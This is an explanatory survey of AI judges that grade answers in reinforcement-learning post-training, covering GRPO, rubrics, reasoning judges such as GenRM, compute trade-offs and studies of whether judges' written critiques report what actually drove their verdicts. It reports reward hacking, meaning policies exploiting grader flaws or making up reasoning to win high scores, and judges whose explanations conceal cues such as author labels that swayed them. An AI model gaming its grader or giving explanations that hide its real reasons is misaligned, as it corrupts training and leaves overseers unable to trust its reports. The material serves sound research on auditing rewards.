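# Reasoning judges and task decomposition: how much checkability they restore to AI-graded rewards

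## What it means for a judge's score to be checkable

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. They first pretrain it to predict text, then adjust it in post-training toward the answers people want. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can do the grading when a mathematics problem has a known solution or a coding task comes with tests. No such program exists for medical advice or a short story, so developers often use a language model, called the judge, to grade them.

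A judge's score is hard to audit because it is a number with no explanation, and whatever produced it lies in the parameters of a network. To make scores easier to audit, developers commonly have the judge write out its reasoning before it scores, or split the task into narrow claims or criteria and check each one separately.

Both remedies are now used in production. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it pairs its training data with rubrics (lists of written criteria) and has a text-generating model do the scoring. This replaces the older kind of reward model, which outputs only a number. The same network serves as both the judge and the model being trained.

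### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score it receives the reward. One common algorithm for connecting the two is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a whole group of answers, and the judge scores every one. GRPO then works out how each answer did against its siblings:

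advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. A further penalty can keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself, though Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left that penalty out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The DeepSeekMath run used groups of 64 answers per question, while Liu and colleagues used groups of 8.

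Suppose a judge gives four answers the scores 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages come out at −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Adding a point to every score would change nothing, since only differences within the group count. Small differences can count a great deal, however. With scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, a stronger push than the two-point lead earned in the first group. So a turn of phrase that pleases the judge by a tenth of a point can matter as much to training as a real improvement. (Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, among them Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*.)

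### When the score and the goal come apart

Developers can't directly measure how good an answer is, so the reward they train on is a proxy, a score that is usually higher for better answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true value of an answer minus its measured reward. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward while the true value falls. Typically, both rise together at first, before the true value starts to fall.

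*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and illustrates it with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two reward functions therefore rank these behaviours in opposite orders. A pair of reward functions is hackable if any such reversal exists, meaning that there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions.

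The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions will rank at least two policies in opposite orders, except pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function is constant. The theorem shows that such a reversal exists, not that training would lead to it. Nearly any practical judge will overrate some answers, so what matters is how easily a policy finds them and whether anyone can notice.

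A judge can accept a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Both errors distort training, but false positives are more dangerous because they compound: the policy learns to produce more answers of the same kind, and the judge accepts those too.

The same danger appears without any training in best-of-N selection. As *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a model writes N candidate answers, a verifier (a judge of correctness) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. More candidates raise the chance that at least one is strong, but also the chance that one exploits a flaw in the scoring, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes for large N. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains something that wins top marks undeservedly. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is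 1 percent with a single draw, about 15 percent with 16 draws, and about 47 percent with 64. If no legitimate answer scores as high, the user gets the undeserving one. GRPO faces the same odds in every group it samples, and its training then makes such answers more common.

### Three graders of one answer

How much anyone can know about a judge in advance depends heavily on what kind of grader it is. A case from the medical training set released with *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) illustrates the differences. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) and a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The reference answer multiplies 40 × 65 × 0.3 to get a full correction of 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting too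 fast can harm the patient. (These are the dataset's figures and not clinical advice.) A policy might apply the formula correctly and write confidently, but recommend all 780 mEq within four hours.

The simplest grader is an exact-match program. It extracts the final dose, compares it with 150, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It gives this answer 0. Anyone who reads its few lines can predict that score without running it, and can also predict its mistakes. It will reject "150 mmol", which is the same amount for bicarbonate, and accept an answer that reaches 150 through nonsensical reasoning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives similar cases from mathematics, where a rule-based checker may reject 90° because the key has 0.5π, or 180 minutes because the key has 3 hours. Programmers add rules for equivalent forms, and the resulting checkers seldom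 accept a wrong answer but still reject some right ones.

A discriminative verifier, by contrast, is a language model trained on many answers labelled correct or incorrect. It writes no text and outputs only a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. For the 780 mEq answer it might return 0.83, or 0.12. An auditor can learn some things beforehand, such as which examples went into training and how often the verifier was right on a test set, but these facts describe the verifier's overall behavior. No sentence or line of code states which medical answers will pass, so an auditor can learn this answer's score only by running the verifier on it.

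The third grader is a general-purpose language model given an instruction. In one baseline, Gunjal and colleagues ask it to "rate the overall quality" of an answer with a single integer, from 1 for a very poor answer up to 10 for an excellent one. They rescale that integer to between 0 and 1 and use it as the reward. Suppose the model returns 7 for the 780 mEq answer.

This grader's instruction is in plain English, but it doesn't mention doses or overcorrection, or specify how many points a dangerous recommendation should lose. The rule that made this answer a 7 rather than a 3 is in the model's parameters, as it is for the discriminative verifier. Weng and colleagues write that the criteria of generic judges "remain opaque", which seems right even though anyone can read the prompt. Sometimes the printed score isn't even the reward. Liu and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 9 and average the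 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 produces a reward of 6.5.

### The Rule of Least Power

Web engineers faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained models on model-written grades. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a finding of the World Wide Web Consortium's technical architecture group, advises publishers to choose the least powerful computer language that will do the job, because the more a language can compute, the less anyone can work out about a program in it without running it. It ranks languages from plain descriptions, such as HTML pages or the contents of a database, through limited logical languages, such as access-control lists, to general programming languages, such as Java and C, which can compute anything a computer can. Programs can easily average, plot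 and search a weather forecast published as a table of data. If the same forecast is inside a Java applet, a search engine can't read it, and generally the only way to learn what the applet does is to run it and watch.

They add that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure, partly because an analyst can find the holes. Being able to find them is what matters for a reward, because training a policy acts as a constant search for holes in its grader. A developer who can find them first by reading the grader has an advantage over one who must wait for them to appear in training.

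A free-text grading instruction is harder to check than a program. A Java program may be unpredictable in practice, but every statement in it has one defined meaning. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, contrasts natural language, which can express almost anything we know but allows several readings of the same sentence, with formal languages, many of which allow only one reading but can express less. An instruction also has no grammar that could expose a mistake, because any string of characters is a valid prompt (*LLMON*, 2026). Its effect also depends on which model reads it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that a grading prompt's wording, formatting and required output format can change the scores.

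Computing power alone doesn't explain the difficulty, though. A discriminative verifier performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and always stops, which makes it formally weaker than Java, but nobody can work out its rule by reading its billions of parameters. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn allow for this when they write that language power and complexity have many dimensions. They also warn that a language has to be strong enough for its task, because clumsy patches around one that is too weak create confusion too. The growing lists of equivalence rules in mathematics checkers are a fair example. For the bicarbonate question, an exact match on "150" is easy to analyse but measures only a fraction of what makes the advice good.

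### Four questions

Papers on judges often describe a method as "interpretable" or "transparent", and the words cover several properties that can come apart. It helps to ask about them separately:

1. Can someone inspect the scoring rule in advance, before any answer arrives?
2. Can someone review a single verdict afterwards?
3. Is the record faithful, that is, does it state what in fact produced the verdict?
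4. Does the check still hold when a policy is optimizing against it?

The exact-match program does well on the first three because its code is the rule, anyone can repeat the comparison by hand, and the comparison alone determines the verdict. It only partly meets the fourth. Flattery can't make it count 780 as a match for 150, but it rewards only the final figure, and Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained with this kind of grader can guess, or make up the reasoning that leads to a correct result.

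The second and third questions are easy to confuse. A reviewer may agree with every word of a judge's written explanation even though the verdict came from something the explanation leaves out, such as the confident tone of the answer. The reviewer has then checked the explanation but not how the judge reached its verdict. The fourth question is also separate, since a judge might happen to resist exploitation even if nobody can inspect it, and a rule that everybody can read might be trivial to game. Reading can suggest weaknesses, but only testing a learned judge under optimization can show how well it holds up.

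### What each remedy would add

Written reasoning addresses the second question most directly. A reasoning judge writes a critique before giving its score, while a non-reasoning judge goes straight to the score. For the 780 mEq answer, a reasoning judge might write that the formula and multiplication are right, but that giving the full amount within four hours risks overcorrection and a first dose near 150 mEq would be safer, so the answer deserves a 3. A physician can dispute each of these statements, and a calculator can confirm the multiplication. If the judge had praised the dose and given a 9, the critique would show a reviewer where the judge went wrong, which the score alone could not. But the critique doesn't make the rule itself any easier to inspect beforehand. It also can't establish by itself whether the concern about overcorrection lowered the score or merely accompanied a low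 score that had other causes.

Splitting the task changes what the judge has to decide. One way is to cut the answer into sub-claims and check each separately. "40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780" can be checked with a program, "this formula gives the total bicarbonate deficit" against a textbook, and "the patient should receive all of it within four hours" against a clinical guideline. The last claim fails its check. The other way is to write a rubric. For this question the dataset lists seven criteria, including the correct formula (weight 5), a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq (weight 5) and an explanation of why the first correction is only partial (weight 4). The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. Weng and colleagues write their criteria before training starts and apply the same ones to every answer. They use code to check the criteria that a program can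 test exactly, such as length limits or forbidden words, and a language model to judge the rest.

A rubric therefore lets an auditor inspect the scoring rules before training. From the dataset's weights, anyone can work out that an answer recommending the full 780 mEq loses the 9 points for dose and justification but can still keep up to 13 of the 22 positive points. A physician might well find that too generous and change the weights, which would be impossible if the judge were only told to "rate the overall quality".

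But the criteria are still sentences, and a language model still decides whether an answer meets them. The model could misread the last of the seven, which has a weight of −1 and the title "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", while its text describes an answer that does not mention the risk. A judge that goes by the text will deduct a point from an answer that omits the risk, but one that goes by the title will deduct it from the better answer, which mentions the risk.

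## How a judge that reasons in writing produces a score

A reasoning judge writes a critique, but a reward has to be a number, so the judge needs a procedure for turning the critique into a score. Much later work builds on GenRM, a procedure that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. They tested it mainly on mathematics, where a program can usually check whether a solution is right.

### Scoring with the word "Yes"

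The verifiers they set out to improve are discriminative. Such a verifier reads a problem x and a proposed solution y, computes a single raw number z, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

r(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training pushes r towards 1 on correct solutions and towards 0 on incorrect ones by minimising

loss = −[average of log r(x, y) over correct solutions] − [average of log(1 − r(x, y)) over incorrect solutions]

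An incorrect solution that scores 0.999 contributes −log(0.001), about 6.9, to the second average, while one that scores 0.0015 contributes next to nothing.

GenRM gets its number from ordinary text prediction. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Zhang and colleagues show the model the problem and the solution, add the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and take the probability of "Yes" as the score:

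score = p(Yes | x, y, question)

GenRM learns to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. Its training data also includes correct solutions to imitate, which improved its checking. With this format alone and no critique, GenRM performed about as well as a discriminative verifier, or slightly better.

The bigger change is to let the model write first. After the instruction "Let's verify step by step" it produces a critique v, and only then comes the question:

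score = p(Yes | x, y, v, question)

The model samples its critique at random, so a second run would give a different critique and perhaps a different score. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K critiques, normally 32, and average the results:

score = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, v₁, question) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K, question)]

They call this majority voting, although it averages the probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose 20 critiques end with a 0.6 probability of "Yes" and 12 end with 0.05. A simple count would accept the solution by 20 votes to 12, but the average probability is about 0.39.

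### Where the training critiques came from

GenRM also needs examples of critiques to learn from, and human-written ones are expensive. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write them. The obvious recipe is to ask for critiques and keep those whose verdict matches the known answer. But with only two possible verdicts, a critique that ends in a guess survives half the time. So they also gave Gemini a reference solution, meaning any solution that reaches the correct final answer, to help it spot faults, and then filtered by verdict. (Because the automatic answer checker makes mistakes too, they used a solution's critiques only if more than half of them agreed with the checker.)

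The researchers removed the reference before training GenRM, since GenRM won't have one when it is used. GenRM's critiques still contain many lines headed "Expected Answer", a leftover from the reference, and GenRM has to fill these in from its own working.

Some of GenRM's critiques reach the right verdict for partly wrong reasons, and a filter that checks only verdicts can't catch them. In one test problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12 percent. GenRM's critique identifies the mixed units in the division and gives the correct answer, 20 percent. It also wrongly claims that the addition failed to convert minutes to hours. The filter would still keep this critique,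 because its verdict on the solution, "No", is correct.

### The cable subscription

The method works well in the paper's best-known example, a math word problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, and to Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20 percent off as a bundle. How much does he save?

The solution prices the bundle at 80 percent of $10, or $8, so its answer is that Tim pays $18 and saves $42. This is wrong because the items in the bundle cost $10 "each". The bundle costs 80 percent of $20, or $16, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

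The discriminative verifier gives the wrong solution a score of 0.999. GenRM's critique accepts the first two steps, corrects the $8 to $16, carries the correction through to $34 and ends with "No". Its score, averaged over 32 critiques, is 0.0015. The probabilities of "Yes" therefore add up to only 0.048, so no single critique can have given "Yes" even a 5 percent chance. A reader can check the critique's arithmetic by hand, but the discriminative verifier gives no reasoning to check.

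The gains were large across whole test sets. On two word-manipulation tasks, best-of-N selection with a verifier built on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, raised the share of problems solved from 5 to 45.3 percent. A program wrote flawless training critiques for those tasks. On GSM8K, a Gemma2-9B verifier choosing among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, a verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised it from 28 to 44.6 percent.

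However, those starting figures are for a single attempt with no verifier, so part of each gain comes from having several attempts to choose from. GenRM's margin over a discriminative verifier is much smaller. On abstract algebra questions, a single attempt succeeded 37.9 percent of the time, the discriminative verifier raised that to 50 percent, and GenRM raised it to 53.5 percent. On elementary mathematics, the discriminative verifier reached 90.6 percent and GenRM reached 91.1 percent.

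### Training judges on their verdicts

GenRM learned by imitating critiques. In 2025 several groups trained judges with reinforcement learning instead, so the judge is the policy being trained. The judge writes a group of critiques about the same answers, a program extracts the verdict from each, and GRPO rewards the critiques whose verdicts match a known label.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge called DeepSeek-GRM this way. The judge scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, and its reward is +1 if the answer labelled best gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards its judge with 1 for naming the better of two answers and 0 for naming the worse. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 or −1 depending on the letter inside the final answer tag.

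None of these rewards looks at the critique. Suppose a judge writes eight critiques about one pair of answers and five of them pick the right one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.77. A careful comparison gets that and so does a lucky guess. (Using −1 in place of 0 gives exactly the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.)

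Guessing is a bigger problem here than in mathematics, where invalid reasoning seldom produces the correct number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that judges comparing two answers often chose the right one but wrote a flawed critique. Some newer methods, including the one in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), reward the critique as well as the choice.

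Rewarding the verdict alone still improves verdicts a lot. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to compare short stories. It agreed with their reference labels 60.0 percent of the time before training, 64.7 percent after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2 percent after GRPO.

The judges also write more substantial critiques than GenRM, which marks answers step by step. DeepSeek-GRM first writes the principles it will apply to the question, then the critique. RM-R1 is instructed to classify each task as reasoning or conversation. For reasoning tasks, including mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers, and for conversation it draws up weighted criteria and quotes from both answers. Whitehouse and colleagues prescribed much less for J1 but found that it still learned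 to outline criteria and write its own reference answers.

The labels need not come from people. For 17,000 of J1's 22,000 training pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues had a model distort the user's request and then answer the distorted version. The answer to the original request is automatically labeled as better. Such pairs take little effort to make, but an answer to the wrong question may be easier to spot than the faults of a policy trained to score well with the judge.

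Some of the critiques used in early training were also written by models that had been told the answer in advance. Before training RM-R1 with reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues told a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3, which answer was preferred and asked it to justify that choice. RM-R1 then imitated about 8,700 of these justifications. It therefore first learned to argue for a conclusion already reached, although in use it must write the argument first. Liu, Wang and colleagues put the right label in the prompt for some of DeepSeek-GRM's early examples, and noticed that the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

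### The judges of 2026

Judges have become much better at picking the right answer since then. One measure is JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. J1's 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0 in 2025, where a pair counted only if the judge chose correctly in both orders. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still puts GPT-4o and the top reward models at about 64 percent. But *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a judge that reaches 88.3. That judge, built from a 26-billion-parameter model, reasons about two answers before giving each a helpfulness score and ranking them. Its developers haven't yet validated it against human preferences in Indian languages.

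Benchmarks of this kind are becoming less useful for distinguishing the strongest judges. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* describes RewardBench, the most widely used one, as close to saturation, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that verdict accuracy no longer cleanly separated GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the other models it tested.

Even a strong judge has to finish its critique, because a program reads the verdict from a tag at the end. Capping the Indic judge's output at 4,096 tokens lowered its JudgeBench score from 88.3 to 83.7, because some critiques ran out of space before the tag. Developers then have to decide how to score a missing verdict. Raychev and colleagues compare each pair of answers in both orders and count an unreadable verdict as zero, so a single readable verdict can decide the comparison. Rules like this are easy to inspect because they are only a few lines of code,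 but they can affect many rewards.

### One answer at a time, or two

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one alone, and pairwise labels are easier to collect than scores. But pairwise judges have position bias, meaning that their verdict can change when the same two answers appear in the opposite order.

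Whitehouse and colleagues measured this by training both kinds of judge on the same data. The table gives their results on pairs of answers to questions with known solutions. A pairwise judge fails to decide when its verdict changes with the order of the answers, and a pointwise judge fails to decide when it gives both answers the same score.

| J1 judge | Consistently correct (%) | Flips or ties (%) |
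|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| 8B, pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 |
| 70B, pairwise | 61.2 | 21.9 |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 |

The first judge in the table was right 59.2 percent of the time when it saw each pair in a single order. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time in one order and 25 percent in both, so the stricter count, which requires the judge to be right in both orders, better shows how well it could tell the answers apart. The judge gets the consistency reward only when it meets that stricter standard, and the reward helped. Raychev and colleagues tried a related bonus that had no effect. They later worked out that it multiplied every correct reward in a GRPO group by the same factor, which was cancelled by dividing by the standard deviation.

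Pointwise scores also suit GRPO better, because every answer in the group needs a reward. Scoring eight answers takes eight pointwise judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Getting a finer score

The weakness of pointwise judging is the tie. If a judge gives most decent answers a 7, GRPO has little to work with. One fix is the expected-score trick, the probability-weighted average that Liu, Yu and colleagues use as their reward:

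expected score = Σ s × p(s | x, y, v), summed over every possible score s

GenRM's score is the same calculation with two possible values, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

Voting also produces finer scores. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from k separate critiques, so 32 critiques turn a scale of 1 to 10 into one of 32 to 320. This raised its average across benchmarks from 69.9 to 71.0. Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained a second model to predict which critiques had led to correct scores, and counted only the half it rated highest, which raised the average to 72.8. However, the second model is discriminative and gives no reason for rejecting a critique.

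### What the critiques cost

A discriminative verifier reads an answer once, while a reasoning judge reads it and then writes hundreds or thousands of tokens one after another. Voting over several judgments multiplies that computation. For problems with a definite answer, the same computing power could instead generate more solutions. The usual way to choose among them is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier.

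Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques for each, and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution, then

cost = S × (1 + λV)

In the main experiments, λ was 2, so 16 solutions with 32 critiques each used 16 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 1,040 units of compute, enough to generate 1,040 solutions without critiques. Earlier comparisons had held the number of solutions fixed, which left out the compute used by the critiques and made them look efficient.

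With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, critiques needed 8 times the compute to match majority voting, and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8 percent. Majority voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, so critiques are mainly worth adding after that point. They also help most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. On the difficult AIME 2024, they nearly doubled the success rate, using 256 times the compute. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing solutions faster than critiques as the compute budget grows. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques as C^0.39, where C is the budget. With ten times the budget, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

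Discriminative verifiers can do better still on a modest compute budget when their scores are combined with voting. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, sampled 32 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025. Majority voting got 66.6 percent right. Picking the solution with the highest verifier score got only 60.8 percent, since one wrong solution with a very high score is enough to decide the answer. Adding up the scores for each distinct final answer and picking the answer with the largest total got 68.8 percent.

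The discriminative verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 1.66 seconds to score all 32 solutions, which had taken about 24 minutes to generate. Heimdall, a reasoning verifier with 32 billion parameters, took 57 minutes to write two critiques of each solution, partly because it is larger. Methods that combined discriminative scores with voting beat Heimdall at every budget under 22.5 minutes per problem. With more time, extra solutions added little and Heimdall's critiques gave better results.

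Majority voting has no obvious counterpart for essays or medical advice, because no two answers will match word for word. For these tasks, the choice is between a judge that writes critiques and one that doesn't, and the evidence is mixed. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long answers, discriminative models mostly did better, but models that generate text did better on mathematical reasoning.

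Accuracy on a fixed test may not be the right way to compare judges. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the reference labels more often than answer-only judges at every size they tried. But when they used both kinds to train story-writing policies, the answer-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo rating (the system used in chess) of 961, as scored by a larger reference judge. The policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the answer-only judges by imitation. The reference judge was also an answer-only model, which may have favoured policies trained by answer-only judges,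 and a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Some developers now try to use written reasoning only where it helps. The method in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) runs the judge five times in parallel and uses an agreement threshold of 0.8 to decide whether the judge should reason in writing. This saves money but leaves many scores without a critique to read, including any that are wrong in the same way on every run.

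### What an auditor can read

When there is a critique, an auditor can redo the arithmetic, check the quotations against the answer, confirm that the program extracted the right verdict, and recompute the average. But a GRPO group of 64 answers with 32 critiques each comes to 2,048 critiques for a single prompt, so people can read only a sample.

The step from critique to verdict happens inside the network. RM-R1 may write out criteria and weights, but no program applies those weights, and the reward depends only on the final letter. GenRM's formula also leaves this step to the network. The probability of "Yes" depends on x and y as well as the critique v, because the model still has the whole solution in its input when it produces the final token. A confident tone that would raise a discriminative verifier's score could therefore raise GenRM's too, whatever the critique contains.

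Using the expected score as the reward slightly widens the gap between the written critique and the reward. Two answers can receive equally favourable critiques and the same printed 6, but rewards of 6.1 and 6.3. GRPO will then push the policy towards the second answer, though nothing in the text explains why it scored higher.

A single critique may not explain the averaged score. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution to a problem about a straight line simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the last term should be −13. The critique they print works through the algebra correctly, identifies the error and ends with "No", but the averaged score is 0.438, not far from an even split. Perhaps many of the other critiques missed the error, or perhaps the verifier still assigned "Yes" a sizeable probability after finding it. An auditor could confirm the first explanation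 by reading the other critiques, but would need the probabilities to check the second, and even those wouldn't explain why the verifier was still uncertain.

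## Whether the written reasoning drives the verdict

A critique implicitly claims that something in the answer caused its score. If a judge gives the 780 mEq bicarbonate answer a 3 and writes that the dose risks overcorrection, the critique implies that an otherwise identical answer recommending 150 mEq would have scored higher. A critique is faithful if the causes it implies are real and it omits nothing that substantially affected the score.

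A critique can influence the verdict and still be unfaithful. If a note says that an expert wrote the answer, the judge may write a kinder critique, which may lead to a higher score. The critique would then affect the score without mentioning the note. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to test whether a critique affects the verdict and whether it reports the verdict's causes.

### Swapping a label

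Researchers look for unreported causes of a verdict by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, called a cue, while keeping the answers the same. If the verdict changes, the cue affected it, and a faithful critique should mention the cue.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence labeling each text with either a made-up source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or a made-up year (1950 or 2025). The judge picked the better text, gave a brief reason, and then judged the same pair again with the labels swapped.

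verdict shift = share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text − the same share after the swap

GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72 percent of the time when that answer carried the 2025 label and the second answer carried the 1950 label. With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer 42 percent of the time. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and perhaps more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

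| Favoured label | Texts | GPT-4o shift (points) | Gemini-2.5-Flash shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | ELI5 | 30 | 16 |
| 2025 over 1950 | LitBench | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown | ELI5 | 18 | – |
| Human over unknown | ELI5 | 7 | 3 |
| Human over unknown | LitBench | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | ELI5 | 4 | 6 |
| Human over language model | LitBench | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | ELI5 | 4 | 5 |
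| Language model over unknown | LitBench | 4 | 5 |

The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of justifications that cite the label as a reason, was zero in every condition. The justifications instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The most important limit of this experiment is that the judge had to give its choice before its reason, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. A reasoning judge, by contrast, writes its critique first. The justifications were also short, which left little room for minor considerations. With 100 pairs, a shift of 3 or 4 points is a net change of three or four verdicts, too few to support much of a conclusion. A date can also be relevant to a factual answer, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. That might justify some of the shift, but it wouldn't justify leaving the date out of the stated reason.

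*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same output format, tested six judges with six kinds of label and found that some judges do mention the labels. Qwen3-235B cited the author's education in 76 percent of its ELI5 justifications. On LitBench, swapping the education labels shifted its verdicts by 74 points, but only 13 percent of its justifications mentioned them. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its ELI5 justifications, although those labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. How often a judge mentions a cue may therefore be a poor guide to how much the cue affects its verdicts.

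Some of these cues affect newer judges less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. To allow for random variation, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat. Reversing the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, or attaching an invented citation to it, still turned verdicts against it. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. The tests didn't count how often the explanations mentioned these cues, so they can't establish whether newer judges' explanations are also more likely to mention what influenced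 the verdict.

### When only the explanation changes

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, set a stricter standard, which they call cue invariance. Changing a cue should leave both the verdict and the explanation as they were:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here r is the verdict, e the explanation, X the texts under comparison, C the cue, and φ any measurable property of the explanation. This condition is easier to test than faithfulness but differs from it. A judge that wrote "I preferred this summary because of its label" would be faithful but fail the test, while one that ignored labels but rewarded length without mentioning it would pass even though its explanation was unfaithful.

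For most of their experiments, Tapwal and colleagues had one language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have won. They then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarizing program. In one condition, the judge gave its verdict under false labels, saw the labels corrected, and could then revise its verdict. Five small open-weight judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time.

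The explanations also changed when the verdicts didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These numbers are hard to take at face value. Under the published formula, a distance above 0.5 means that the two texts' numerical representations point in broadly opposite directions, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict. The same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in later experiments. Even a real change in wording may be harmless. A more informative measure is how often the explanation's language leaned towards the label, which was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B but no more than about 0.10 for three of the five judges.

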